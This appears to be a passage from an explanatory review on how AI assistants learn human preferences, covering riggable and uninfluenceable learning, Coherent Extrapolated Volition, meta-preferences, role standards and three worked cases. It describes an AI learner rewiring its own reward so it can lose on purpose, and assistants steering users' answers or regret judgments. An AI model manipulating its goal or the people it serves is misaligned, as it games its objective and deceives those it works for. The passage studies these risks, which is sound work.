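
Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. An unriggable process rules this out, but the learner can still have a reason to manipulate its goal. Suppose a chess program will play white or black on the toss of a coin and earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each color still has a 50 percent chance of being the one whose win earns the point, so the process is unriggable. But because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the program will make the swap.

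They therefore recommend a stricter standard, under which the goal depends only on facts the learner can't affect. They call such a process uninfluenceable. If the child's parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either one just reveals what both think.

Real people rarely offer that kind of certainty, so Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual method. The system pursues the goal it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, whatever it actually does. A designer could define the savings client's goal as the answer she would have given to a standard questionnaire written before the assistant met her. The assistant might still be able to talk her into a different answer, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

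The method removes a motive for steering, but other problems remain. The assistant has to estimate an answer that the client may never have given. Somebody has to write the questionnaire, and no wording is certain to be neutral. If the client later learns something important, a goal tied to the old questionnaire may be out of date. Armstrong and colleagues tested their ideas in small simulated worlds, where none of these problems arise.

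A value learner could borrow simpler safeguards from experimenters. It could include placebo questions like those at Cornell, present arguments on both sides, and randomly vary the wording to check whether the answers change with it. These steps can detect steering but don't remove a system's incentive to steer, so they work best alongside something like the counterfactual method.

A blunter safeguard is to limit how much a system may change people. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule from Carroll and colleagues that permits a policy only if its results are at least as good as those of doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test and very little else does, so a cautious system would often do nothing. Kanwal and Tran would instead let the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits. One caps the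 conflict it may create between her immediate wants and her long-term values. Another, which they call reflective endorsement, caps how much she may regret the whole course of events in retrospect.

A system could satisfy the second limit by changing how the person later judges the choice. If the assistant talks its client into loving her savings plan, she won't regret it. Kanwal and Tran recognize this risk of manipulation and want separate limits on it. They offer only a mathematical sketch, and they leave open how to measure the conflict or regret and how much of either to allow.

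### Predicting what the person would endorse

If an assistant can predict that a person would regret a choice once she understood it, it might act on that prediction without asking her. The best-known version of this policy comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay about what a superhumanly capable AI should aim for. The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, because he wants it only because he falsely believes it contains the diamond. In another sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition".

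He then considers how far such a prediction can be from the person's current views. He calls the distance short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained, medium if Fred would need a long education before the conclusion looked obvious, and long if today's Fred would find it incomprehensible. He thinks ordinary helpers should act only on short-distance predictions, because people are bad at predicting what their friends would want and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision.

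Yudkowsky would let a very powerful AI depart further from what people ask for, because its mistakes and its obedience could both be catastrophic. If Fred orders a genie to grant a deadly wish and stop arguing, the genie doesn't help him by obeying. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposed acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. The system should be more cautious about acting on a predicted "yes" than about heeding a predicted "no". When people's wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable, it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

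The essay included a note saying it was already obsolete because he had confused a first step, asking what kind of AI people would want, with a description of a good future. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two further problems: nobody knows how to build such a system, and people's values may not converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also raises the second problem, arguing that people have the particular morality of their own culture rather than a hidden goal that all of humanity shares.

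An assistant that serves one person doesn't need humanity to agree, but it still faces the difficulties of full-information theories, including that the order in which an imagined adviser learns things can affect her advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that predicting informed preferences is a partial solution. It works when a person would change her preferences because she learned a fact or reasoned better. It gives no guidance when her preferences drift, when she decides to become a different sort of person, or when she adapts to a bad situation, because her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones.

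Someone also has to decide what "after reflection" means. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that the usual conditions, such as full information, plenty of time and no pressure, are meta-preferences, or preferences about how to form preferences. A person who trusts her gut more than long deliberation might reject them.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored that paper and the theorem that behavior can't reveal preferences without assumptions, has proposed starting from people's meta-preferences. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces the plan, in which the AI does most of the inference about preferences but humans supply the assumptions and the method for combining the results. The system would collect many of a person's small preferences, such as wanting to avoid a dark alley,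 and weight each by how strongly the person holds it. The person's meta-preferences would then raise or lower those weights.

The woman's opinion of her own desires matters, but it doesn't automatically override them. She compares 10 units of enjoyment from late videos with 8.4 units of tiredness. If she firmly wishes that she cared less about videos, the system might cut the weight of that enjoyment by a fifth, to 8, which makes going to bed the better choice. If her wish is vague, the system might cut the weight by only a tenth, to 9, and watching the videos is still the better choice. These weights, like the costs above, are invented.

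This is an attractive way to decide which biases to correct, because it uses the person's standard rather than the designer's. The hard part is then learning the person's weights. Nobody can yet read them from a person's mind, and asking about them brings back all the problems of steering. Armstrong would rely on short hypothetical questions, which give the system less room to influence the person's answers than a long conversation does.

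### Rules that come with a role

Even a perfect prediction of what one person would endorse may not tell a system what to do. For example, a landlord might reflect for a year and still want his AI assistant to deceive tenants. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, warns that coherent and locally legitimate preferences can still lead whole societies into dysfunction.

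Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role. They also conclude that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a good accountant follows the standards of accounting as well as the client's wishes. Such standards could forbid a savings assistant from choosing whichever wording gets more people to enroll, or require it to disclose a fee.

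They could also supply judgments about how bad each kind of error is, which the calculation about asking took for granted. In a pharmacy, missing a dangerous prescription error might be 10 times as bad as wrongly holding up a prescription. The system should then step in whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.09, compared with 0.75 in the earlier example. Such a low threshold wouldn't be justified for a music app. One person's choices can't reveal how to weigh these errors, because that depends partly on how much power a machine should have over her.

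The main difficulty is reaching agreement. Banks, customers and regulators may want different things from a savings assistant, and whoever runs the negotiation can skew the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim to have such standards ready. Agreed rules also can't show whether this client wants to save $200 a month. They can only limit what the assistant may do while that is unknown.

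### Three cases

The policies differ most clearly when applied to particular people. A man always buys the $90 warranty on a $600 washing machine because he thinks one in four machines breaks down and needs replacing, when the true figure is one in twenty. A woman chooses Gambles 1 and 4, reads Savage's argument, understands it and keeps both choices. Another woman keeps watching videos late into the night, though she regrets it every morning.

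| Policy | False belief about odds | Allais pattern kept after explanation | Regretted phone use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy observed choices | Buys the warranty | Keeps the pattern | Offers more videos |
| Follow stated wishes | Buys it if he asks for it | Keeps the pattern if she asks | Sets a limit, then lifts it if she asks at midnight |
| Impose standard axioms | Finds nothing to correct | Changes one of her choices | Finds a conflict but no way to settle it |
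| Show the conflict and ask | Tells him the odds and lets him decide | Has already asked, so leaves it | Gets an answer that depends on the hour |
| Predict what they would endorse | Probably declines the warranty | Leaves it, unless it trusts its prediction over her answer | Probably cuts her viewing |

The man's choice fits the axioms. At the odds he believes, the expected loss is $150, so paying $90 is a bargain, but at the true odds the expected loss is only $30. An assistant should tell him the true failure rate and then do what he says, since the correction takes one sentence and he can check it. If the offer expires before he can reply, the assistant can reasonably predict that he would decline, just as Fred would have asked for the other box. That prediction would be less safe if he had knowingly paid three times the expected loss for peace of mind before.

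The second woman has passed Gilboa's test, so imposing the axioms on her would overrule a considered view. An assistant could reasonably check once that she understood, perhaps by having her explain the argument in her own words. Her answer should then lower its estimate of q. If the estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the assistant should leave her alone under the illustrative costs, and asking again would only wear her down. The assistant should also record her choices alongside her explanation, because instructions served people with Allais-type patterns badly in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

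In the afternoon, the third woman says she wants to stop watching at eleven, but at midnight she says she wants another episode. An assistant can get either answer by choosing when to ask, and if its owner earns money from her viewing, the owner has a reason to have it ask at midnight. Her regret makes it likely that staying up is a mistake, but doesn't prove it. The late evening may be the only time she has to herself, and she might still choose to stay up after weighing the tiredness.

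A limit she sets for herself would allow for both possibilities. Most volunteers in the phone experiment chose to use one. The assistant could offer the limit at an hour she picks in advance and delay any change until the next day. If she then removes it on a quiet afternoon, with no video waiting, the assistant should accept that she no longer wants it.
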